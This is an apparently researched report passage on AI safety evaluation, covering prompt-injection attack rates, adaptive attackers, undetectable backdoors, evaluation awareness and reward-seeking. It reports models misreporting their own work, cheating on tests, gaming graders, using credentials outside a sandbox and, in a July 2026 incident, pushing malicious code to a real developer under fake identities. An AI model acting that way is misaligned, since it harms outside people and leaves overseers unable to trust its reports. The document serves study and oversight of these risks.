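The most reliable result in the table is that Astra and Fable 5.1 both do much better than their predecessors. Comparing the companies is harder because the two sets of attacks differ slightly, and so do the safeguards. OpenAI reports on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Gray Swan ran the Claude models with their standard filters but without their specific defences against prompt injection. That difference should favour Astra, so Anthropic's lead is probably real on these attacks. Most of the other companies' models that Anthropic lists were far behind, at 24% to 53% after 15 attempts.

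Fable 5.1's remaining weakness was concentrated in operating a computer through the screen, as a person would. The rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% for this work, compared with 0.3% for coding. A company that plans to use an agent for screen work should ignore the overall rate of 1.0%.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed collection of attacks tends to make any model released after it look more robust than it is, because the attacks were aimed at earlier models and the developer has had time to train against similar ones. OpenAI acknowledges that it built its own fixed set of jailbreaks to beat earlier models, so those models do worse on it. Half of the set came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is a sensible check on whether Astra has only learned to recognise familiar attacks. Gray Swan's attacks tend to make the models used in its competitions look less robust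 than they are, because contestants tailored attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore leaves them out of its comparison.

A real attacker sees the defence first and then chooses the attack. In its system card, Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used stronger adaptive attacks to bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and warns that fixed benchmarks can give false reassurance. The card also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It later built a stronger version, trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

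| Model | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with an added injection detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The same Opus 5 model looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the original Shade but did much worse against the stronger one. The detector, which inspects material before the model acts on it, blocks most of the attacks, but the attacker eventually got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios with Fable 5.1 and in all 40 with Opus 5.

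These rates don't predict what will happen to customers. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because Shade practised on the same scenarios. Real attackers don't know the details of their target, and each failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice them. The low rates on fixed benchmarks aren't forecasts either, because every success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence. A developer who quotes 1% should also state which attackers were tested and how many tries they had.

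When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as related to hacking, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in the stronger test took that route, and every successful attack came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Anthropic had added the filter to prevent one kind of misuse, but it exposed users to another. Testing the new model alone would have missed this, which is a good reason to test the whole system that customers will use.

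Some adaptive tests find few successful attacks. Shade also attacked Fable 5.1 in 14 computer-use scenarios and succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts. In a separate browsing test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. The browsing result is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the new defences.

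OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a similar problem with fixed tests. The company's latest models had saturated the commonly used ones, so it trained an attacking model through self-play to find new weaknesses. It uses the same approach to train models such as Astra to resist attacks. On OpenAI's internal tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If the remaining 0.21% were the chance of failure on every independent attempt, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with Gray Swan's estimate of 8.5%. The tasks differ, so the gap alone proves little, but a defence will usually look stronger against the kind of attacker it trained with.

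### A distance that mathematics can guarantee

Even if a system withstands every attack that testers try, another attack might succeed. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no attack of a certain kind exists. A certified bound, for example, is a proven statement that changing an input by less than a stated amount cannot change the system's output.

The best-known method for large image classifiers comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts with any classifier, which takes an image and returns a label such as "cat". The user makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. This voting procedure is a new, "smoothed" classifier. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, pB the probability of the runner-up, and s the noise level,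 meaning the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. The winning label can't change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

R = (s/2) × (F(pA) − F(pB))

F is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. F(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of normally distributed values lie below a point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and F(0.01) is about −2.33. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

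This works even in the worst case, where a flat boundary separates images labelled "cat" from images labelled "dog" and the original image is on the cat side. If noise with a spread of 0.5 carries a copy over the boundary only 1% of the time, the boundary must be 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16 away. An attacker who moves the image towards it by less than that leaves the image on the cat side, where most noisy copies are still labelled "cat". Real boundaries are curved and jagged, but none is worse for the defender than a flat one. Cohen and colleagues proved that these two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger distance.

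The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Turning a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white is a change of about 17, far outside the bound. The guarantee therefore covers an invisible change spread over the whole picture, but not a small sticker.

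Anyone quoting such a bound should know its other limits:

- It applies to one image. The next image needs its own calculation.
- It guarantees that the label stays the same, which is no help if the label was wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was both correct and provably stable out to a distance of 0.5 for 49% of images.
- It holds with high probability, not certainty, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes. Users have to estimate pA from a sample. By the rule of three, 300 noisy copies that all get the same label put pA at 99% or more with 95% confidence.
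- More noise gives a larger s, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers pA. Improving pA alone gains little: cutting the errors tenfold, to pA = 0.999, raises R only from 1.16 to about 1.55.

Later researchers extended the method to regions with other shapes, and some found negative results about smoothing, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

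None of this carries over to the claim people most want to make about a language model, that its output will be harmless. Images have a natural measure of distance, and a tiny change to the pixels leaves a cat looking like a cat, but text has no equivalent. "Give the child one tablet" and "give the child ten tablets" differ by one word, while "Ring 999 if the pain spreads" and "you need an ambulance once it hurts elsewhere" give the same advice in almost entirely different words. Any radius around a harmless sentence will therefore include harmful ones. Researchers can still certify narrower properties, for example that a filter will classify a text the same way if someone swaps up to three words for synonyms on a fixed list, but an attacker can change more words or use ones that aren't on the list.

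### Proving things about a whole network

Unlike smoothing, which needs only the classifier's outputs, neural network verification uses the network's parameters to try to prove that every input in some range leads to an acceptable output. A common method is to follow the range through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes that range to the next layer, and so on to the output. If the whole output range is acceptable, the proof is complete.

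The ranges grow too wide because a simple verifier doesn't account for when two units depend on the same a. It would calculate a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for a − a, which is always zero. Over many layers, this excess width can make the final range useless. Exact methods avoid the problem by considering separately whether each unit is on or off, but a network with 300 such units has 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Good solvers skip nearly all of them, though how many they can skip depends on the network.

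By 2026, verification could handle small control networks over fairly wide ranges of input, and image classifiers with millions of parameters for very small changes to an image. Frontier models are thousands of times larger. They also generate text one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next, so a slight uncertainty about the first word can lead to a different answer. The September 2026 system cards therefore report robustness as measured rates of attack success.

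Defining mathematically which outputs are acceptable may be harder than coping with the size of AI systems. Faster computers and better solvers help with size, but somebody still has to write the definition.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes designing AI systems from the start so that they can be proved to meet a safety specification. The specification describes mathematically which effects of the AI are acceptable, and a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and the paper argues that equally safety-critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. It also argues that above some level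 of risk, the developer should carry the burden of proof.

Suppose a neural network controls the valve that fills a water tank nine metres deep. According to the world model, the water rises by at most 0.1 metres a minute, the level sensor is accurate to within 0.3 metres, and the valve takes at most two minutes to close. The specification requires that the water never rise above nine metres. The verifier proves that the network signals the valve to close whenever the sensor reads eight metres or more. When the reading first reaches eight, the water is no higher than 8.3 metres, and it can rise at most another 0.2 metres while the valve closes, so it stops at 8.5 metres or below. The proof covers every sequence of events that the world model allows, so it gives an assurance that no amount of testing could.

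If a branch jams the valve open, the tank overflows even though the proof is correct, because the world model did not include branches. The specification is also incomplete, since a network that never opened the valve would satisfy it and leave the town without water.

An engineer can fix both problems in a tank. The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can fix them for a system that works in an open-ended setting, like the hospital's chatbot or an agent with an email account. The world model would have to cover what frightened patients do with advice and what strangers might write to the agent. The specification would have to define harm. In a safety case, the proof would resolve one defeater but leave two, about the world model and the specification, that are at least as difficult.

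One reply is that a world model only needs limits wide enough to contain the truth, such as "at most 0.1 metres a minute", and doesn't have to predict everything. That works well for water, because the size of the pipe limits how fast a tank can fill. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a persuasive message can get a person to do. A tight limit may be false, but if the modeller allows for any response, the verifier can't prove that any useful message is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues think this research could plausibly produce guarantees feasibly, with systems that remain competitive. That seems right for controlled industrial settings, but the objection still applies to open ones until someone produces a usable world model of how people behave.

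Guarantees are easier to get for the ordinary software around a model than for the model itself. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere argue that making models more robust is not enough on its own. They propose treating the model as an untrusted component and having the surrounding system enforce the rules. For example, an email gateway could refuse to send anything to an address that the user hasn't approved. This rule is precise enough for conventional code to enforce, and it holds even if every prompt injection succeeds. However, it can't stop an agent from sending false figures to an approved colleague, and each extra rule prevents the agent from doing something that might have been useful.

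### What AI-written proofs change

Writing a formal proof, one detailed enough for a computer to check every step, used to take experts so long that it was practical for few software projects. That is changing quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2, and the original proof fills more than 100 dense pages. Because a computer checks each step, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the formal proof.

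Easily produced proofs could greatly improve the software that contains and supervises AI systems. When Claude broke into real organisations during hacking exercises, a configuration mistake had left an internet connection open. Engineers can state precisely the claim that nothing on a machine can reach the public internet. If proofs took almost no effort, they could require one before every exercise, though it would hold only if their description of the network matched the real cables and settings.

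Specifications haven't become easier to write in the same way. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than three centuries. There is no agreed one-line definition of "harmless" or "what the user would have wanted". An AI can draft a specification and may well flag that the tank's controller could leave the town without water. But people still have to decide whether the draft captures what they want, and a proof checker can't help with that, because it accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. As machines take over the proving, reviewers should focus on the definitions and assumptions.

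### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Mathematics can also show that some kinds of assurance are impossible. A backdoor is a hidden response that someone builds into a model and can trigger with specially made inputs. Suppose a customs agency hires a contractor to train a classifier that picks parcels for inspection. A dishonest contractor could deliver one that works well on every test but never picks a parcel whose declaration has been slightly and secretly altered.

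Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a contractor hired to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect. Their first result holds for any classifier, as long as the tester can only submit inputs and look at outputs. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves differently from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature. To find one of those inputs, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can do, so even ten million clean tests would be no evidence against this backdoor.

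The second result applies to certain learning methods that build a classifier from randomly chosen features. For these methods, a tester who has the complete model and its training data still can't find the backdoor. The contractor can run the prescribed training program on the prescribed data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers the program uses.

Both results assume a malicious contractor who controls the training or the finished model. They also assume that the relevant cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe, and that the tester has realistic computing power, since an unlimited search would find the backdoor. The first result doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can read the parameters. The second covers methods much simpler than those behind frontier models, so it doesn't show whether anyone could hide a backdoor that well in one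 of them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) rejects the comparison with cryptography for backdoors that an attacker plants by corrupting the training data.

A customer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disarm it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues studied this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). Randomised smoothing also offers limited protection. If the customs agency adds the noise itself, the bound holds whatever the contractor did, as long as the secret alteration is smaller than R.

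The agency could also supply the random numbers and repeat the training to see whether it gets the same classifier. This would expose the tampering in the second result. The check is practical for a small model, but for a frontier model it would take as much computation as the original training run.

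## Tests of whether a model behaves as intended

Jailbreaks and prompt injections need an attacker, but a model can also do harm that nobody involved wants, by deceiving its user, cheating on a task or going beyond its permissions. Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. One genuine success proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but an alignment test has to establish what the model *will* do when it gets the chance to misbehave, which UK AISI calls "a significantly harder scientific problem".

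### A temptation, many runs and a judge

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its coding agent respects its permissions. Testers ask the agent to repair a payroll program, but the last step needs a database that the agent is not allowed to open. A colleague's password is in a folder that the agent can reach but has been told to leave alone. The agent passes if it reports that it is stuck and fails if it uses the password. The testers repeat the scenario many times because a model's choices are partly random, and they write variations with other temptations. A judge, usually another model, reads and scores each transcript. The developer then reports the share of runs in which the agent misbehaved.

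Tests of AI agents often use another model to simulate the agent's surroundings. In the auditing tool Petri, an "auditor" model invents a realistic reply to every command, so the agent can seem to send emails or visit websites without actually doing so.

A scenario can be ambiguous or unconvincing. If the instructions don't clearly forbid access to the folder, the agent may use the password because it misunderstood them. The agent may also recognise a trap if the password is too conveniently placed. A simulated environment can also reveal that the agent is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 89% of runs of simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

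A large number of runs can also be misleading, since a thousand runs of ten scenarios provide little evidence about an eleventh. Runs may also end too early. In the same exercises, 153 of 200 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text the model can process before they reached their planned end, so its measured rate of misbehaviour may be too low.

The judge's mistakes matter most when misbehaviour is rare. Let p be the true share of bad runs, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. The reported rate is then

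p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, and a judge catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. In 10,000 runs, the judge flags 80 bad runs and 198 good ones, so the measured rate of misbehavior is 2.8%, and most of the flagged runs are harmless. If the next model never misbehaved, the same judge would still flag 2% of its runs.

A model's account of its own work can also mislead a person who is checking an automated grader's verdicts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a case in which a grader had marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. Peralice skimmed the runs, found the model's description of its work convincing, and suspected bugs in the grader. After looking more closely, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

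Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests, so the claim depends heavily on the details of those tests.

### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with more permissive safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low.

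One of the tests put Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox, a closed environment for running an agent, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. A slightly different judge or a few unusual scenarios could easily explain the gap between 3.1% and 3.3%, but the fall from 39% is too large for that. The 3.1% rate is still about one scenario in 32, although a properly built sandbox would give the model fewer opportunities to do this.

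The low rating is a judgement about catastrophe, and it depends on more than test scores. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models of that time were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that their known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment across many situations was very unlikely. It adds that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. Alignment tests mainly support the claim about hidden misalignment, which also rests on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its knowledge of how it trained these ones. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

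In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during hacking exercises had made the company less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the newer system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is still low. He describes Anthropic's marginal risk ratings as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call, but he thinks the results are usually good.

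One finding makes the favourable test results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, internal readouts connected a model's awareness of being tested to something it chose to do in 43% of transcripts. As cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator examined each transcript using tools for reading a model's internal states (covered in the next section), and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the readouts connected the awareness to a concrete choice or action. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

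The second finding comes from the British institute's own testing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is higher than Anthropic's 43% partly because the institute included cases where the model raised the possibility once and then ignored it, which Anthropic did not. The two organisations also used different scenarios.

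### What a low rate can hide

A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. In the formula below, w is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a is its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and b is its rate in the others. The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

If w is 96%, b has a weight of only 4%. The next table uses hypothetical figures for a model that misbehaves in 1% of test runs and suspects a test only 1% of the time in real use.

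| Rate when it suspects a test (a) | Rate when it does not (b) | Overall rate in the test | Overall rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04% | 0% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.6% | 10.6% | 1% | 10.5% |
| 0% | 25% | 1% | 24.8% |

All four models get the same test score, but the worst misbehaves in real use more than 2,000 times as often as the best.

A perfect score would leave much of this doubt in place. If the model passed all of 1,000 independent runs, the upper limit on its overall failure rate would be 0.3% by the rule of three. But it would have suspected nothing in only about 40 of those runs, and passing 40 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%. The developer would need about 25,000 runs in total to lower the limit for unsuspecting runs to 0.3%.

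Sorting the transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test doesn't fully solve the problem. Models are more likely to suspect a test when the scenario is crude, so the runs without suspicion may differ in other ways, such as offering weaker temptations. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of some of its models, including Mythos. This may have taught them to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

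Cheema's main criticism is that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little to no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43% figure can't fill this gap because it indicates only that awareness influenced a choice. The model might have followed the rules more carefully, which would make it look safer than it is, or taken a harmful step because it believed nothing was real, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic says the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

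### Attempts to measure the gap

The simplest experiment is to tell the model it is being tested. Peralice took an environment in which Claude models often cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of a larger set of tests designed to tempt it. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a known flaw in the scoring, it exploited the flaw.

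This measurement suggests that the tests make the model look better than it is, and the system card has no measurement of this kind. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment with the added line used a single environment, chosen because the change had seemed especially revealing there in earlier work.

Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which removing passages about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, while inserting such passages from other transcripts made it less common. The effect was only partial, possibly because deleting the visible words leaves some of the underlying awareness in place.

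*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared how agents on long tasks responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in tests and in real use. All six models handled these moments worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large one. Its behaviour improved when the stated purpose was correct and worsened when it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

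These results conflict less than they seem to, because Peralice's added line told the model what the test was for as well as that it was a test. A model that thinks somebody is measuring its honesty has a reason to be honest, whereas one that thinks it is solving a hacking puzzle may treat a restriction as part of the puzzle. The direction of the gap therefore depends on what the model thinks the test is, and a developer has to measure it for each kind of test. Hsu and Arnesen's method requires a record of real use, so developers can't use it to measure the gap before a model's first deployment.

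### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a mistaken belief of this kind had consequences outside the test. UK AISI was testing models on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. In its first report, UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

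In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to a real developer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake identities to push for the code to be accepted. A human reviewer rejected it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Throughout the run, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

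Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute tested whether this was an honest mistake. They recreated the run in a simulation that began just before the attack, using a summary of the model's earlier work. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue and, separately, asked it about the situation.

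After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Also adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1, also frequently continued attacks that, when asked, they said would harm real people. That result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between answers and actions.

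The models that called the developer simulated often gave bad reasons, and the researchers listed 15 that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited a project file that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. It also argued circularly that the designers must have planted the developer, because the exercise must have a solution and this was the only route left. In 12% of responses, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June of that year.

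All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning toward whatever conclusion makes it acceptable to finish the task. They note that less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. Habit is another possible explanation, since most hacking exercises given to models really are simulated, but habit alone doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 attacked in situations where it would say, if asked, that the target was real. The researchers acknowledge that their investigation relies heavily on what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

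The "personas" were real people, so a model's statement that it is in a simulation is poor evidence that it is in one. OpenAI has also found apparent awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

### Why newer models did better

To see how widespread the behaviour was, the institute's researchers wrote 100 new simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also classified the reasons the models gave for not doing so.

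| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
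| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5's is more reassuring. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because of obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone further. OpenAI's later models attempted delivery more often. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported this increase in September. Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model usually recognised that it was in a simulation, although its instructions still prohibited the attacks.

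Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute's researchers say they cannot confidently credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognise an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. The researchers read some transcripts from their recreation of the incident and found that models generally didn't attack when they suspected an alignment test.

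Both explanations are probably partly right. The institute's doubt applies only to the low scores, since suspecting an alignment test can hardly have made a model that attempted delivery 60% of the time look good. But the low scores don't carry over to every test. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3% of these new exercises, but it often continued the attack when the researchers placed it in the middle of the July incident. In Anthropic's recreation of one of its own incidents, mentioned earlier, Mythos 5.1's rate was about 30%, which was well below Mythos 5's but a hundred times its own rate in the institute's exercises.

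Opus 5.5's clean record is also statistically limited. Its 300 runs repeated 100 scenarios three times each, so the upper limit on its failure rate could be nearer 3% than 1%. Neither figure applies to situations that the model does not identify as possible tests.

To tell whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise the tests, researchers would need to compare old and new models in scenarios that neither recognises as an alignment test. If the newer ones still behaved better, training would explain the improvement. The institute is trying to make its simulations more realistic, but the models are also getting better at recognising them.

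### How training can teach a model to please its grader

Models might well behave better when their input suggests that they are being scored, because developers train them by scoring their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, does the scoring. A model could earn a high score by doing what its developers want, or by inferring what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both strategies produce the same behaviour, so training can't favour the first. The second strategy is useful on almost any task with a grader, so more training is likely to strengthen it.

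Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this second tendency reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to measure it. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model guided only by its developers' wishes would break the promise less often after training on the first set than on the second. The researchers used documents because a model might recognise a statement in its instructions as part of a test.

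They applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version looks very honest in the right-hand column and very dishonest in the middle one, although only its beliefs about the grader and the leadership differed. On a set of coding tasks, the model also sided more with the grader as training continued, while its responses to other authorities changed comparatively little.

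A reward-seeking model could behave honestly on an alignment test only because it expects a grader to reward honesty. Its good scores would not show how it behaves when it expects no grader or a careless one. Training it on more such tests might only teach it what graders reward in those situations. Højmark and colleagues found that models can also game tests for reward-seeking. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

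The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce reward-seeking, but not how much of it remains in released models. Those models do get safety training, o3 is old by the standards of 2026, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Still, developers of current models use a lot of reinforcement learning, and Mythos 5's behaviour in July fits a related pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they stress that their evidence is indirect.

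*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing information about particular tests, training environments and oversight methods from the text that models learn from. With less information about its graders, a model would be less able to tailor its behavior to them. The proposal seems worth trying, but Cam concedes the case for it so far relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. It also would not stop a model from learning about its graders during reinforcement learning.

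### The low rating and the doubts of staff

Two weeks after the release of Mythos 5.2, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 24 November 2026). According to the article, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

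OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

The low rating is for Mythos 5.2 and the staff doubts are about stronger, unreleased models, so the two don't contradict each other. The doubts are also opinions, and the number of worried employees doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves. But these employees may have seen test results that outsiders have not, and both companies treat a slowdown as a real possibility in their replies.

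Anthropic's reply also points to a weakness in using release as the main decision point. An agent inside an AI company may have access to valuable code and the systems that train its successors, so it can do serious harm before any customer uses it. The developer therefore needs evidence about the agent's behaviour before staff start relying on it, when there is no record of real use to compare with test results.

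## Explaining how a model reaches its output

Behavioural tests could not show whether Anthropic's newer models had learned to respect limits or had behaved well because they recognised the tests. Someone who knew how a model arrived at its actions could tell which. Researchers try to learn this by studying the reasoning a model writes before it answers and the numbers it computes while producing each word.

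### Planting a hint

A chain of thought can leave out whatever determined the model's answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model got there. The model generates it in the same way as any other text. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects the process that produced the output.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested the faithfulness of two models by planting hints. Young (2026) reports their results in *Lie to Me* and repeats the test on 12 open-weight models. A model answers a multiple-choice question with four options, then answers it again with an added hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the researcher infers that the hint caused the switch and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought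 acknowledges the hint.

When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, the models gave different reasons for the answer. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't a way to save space.

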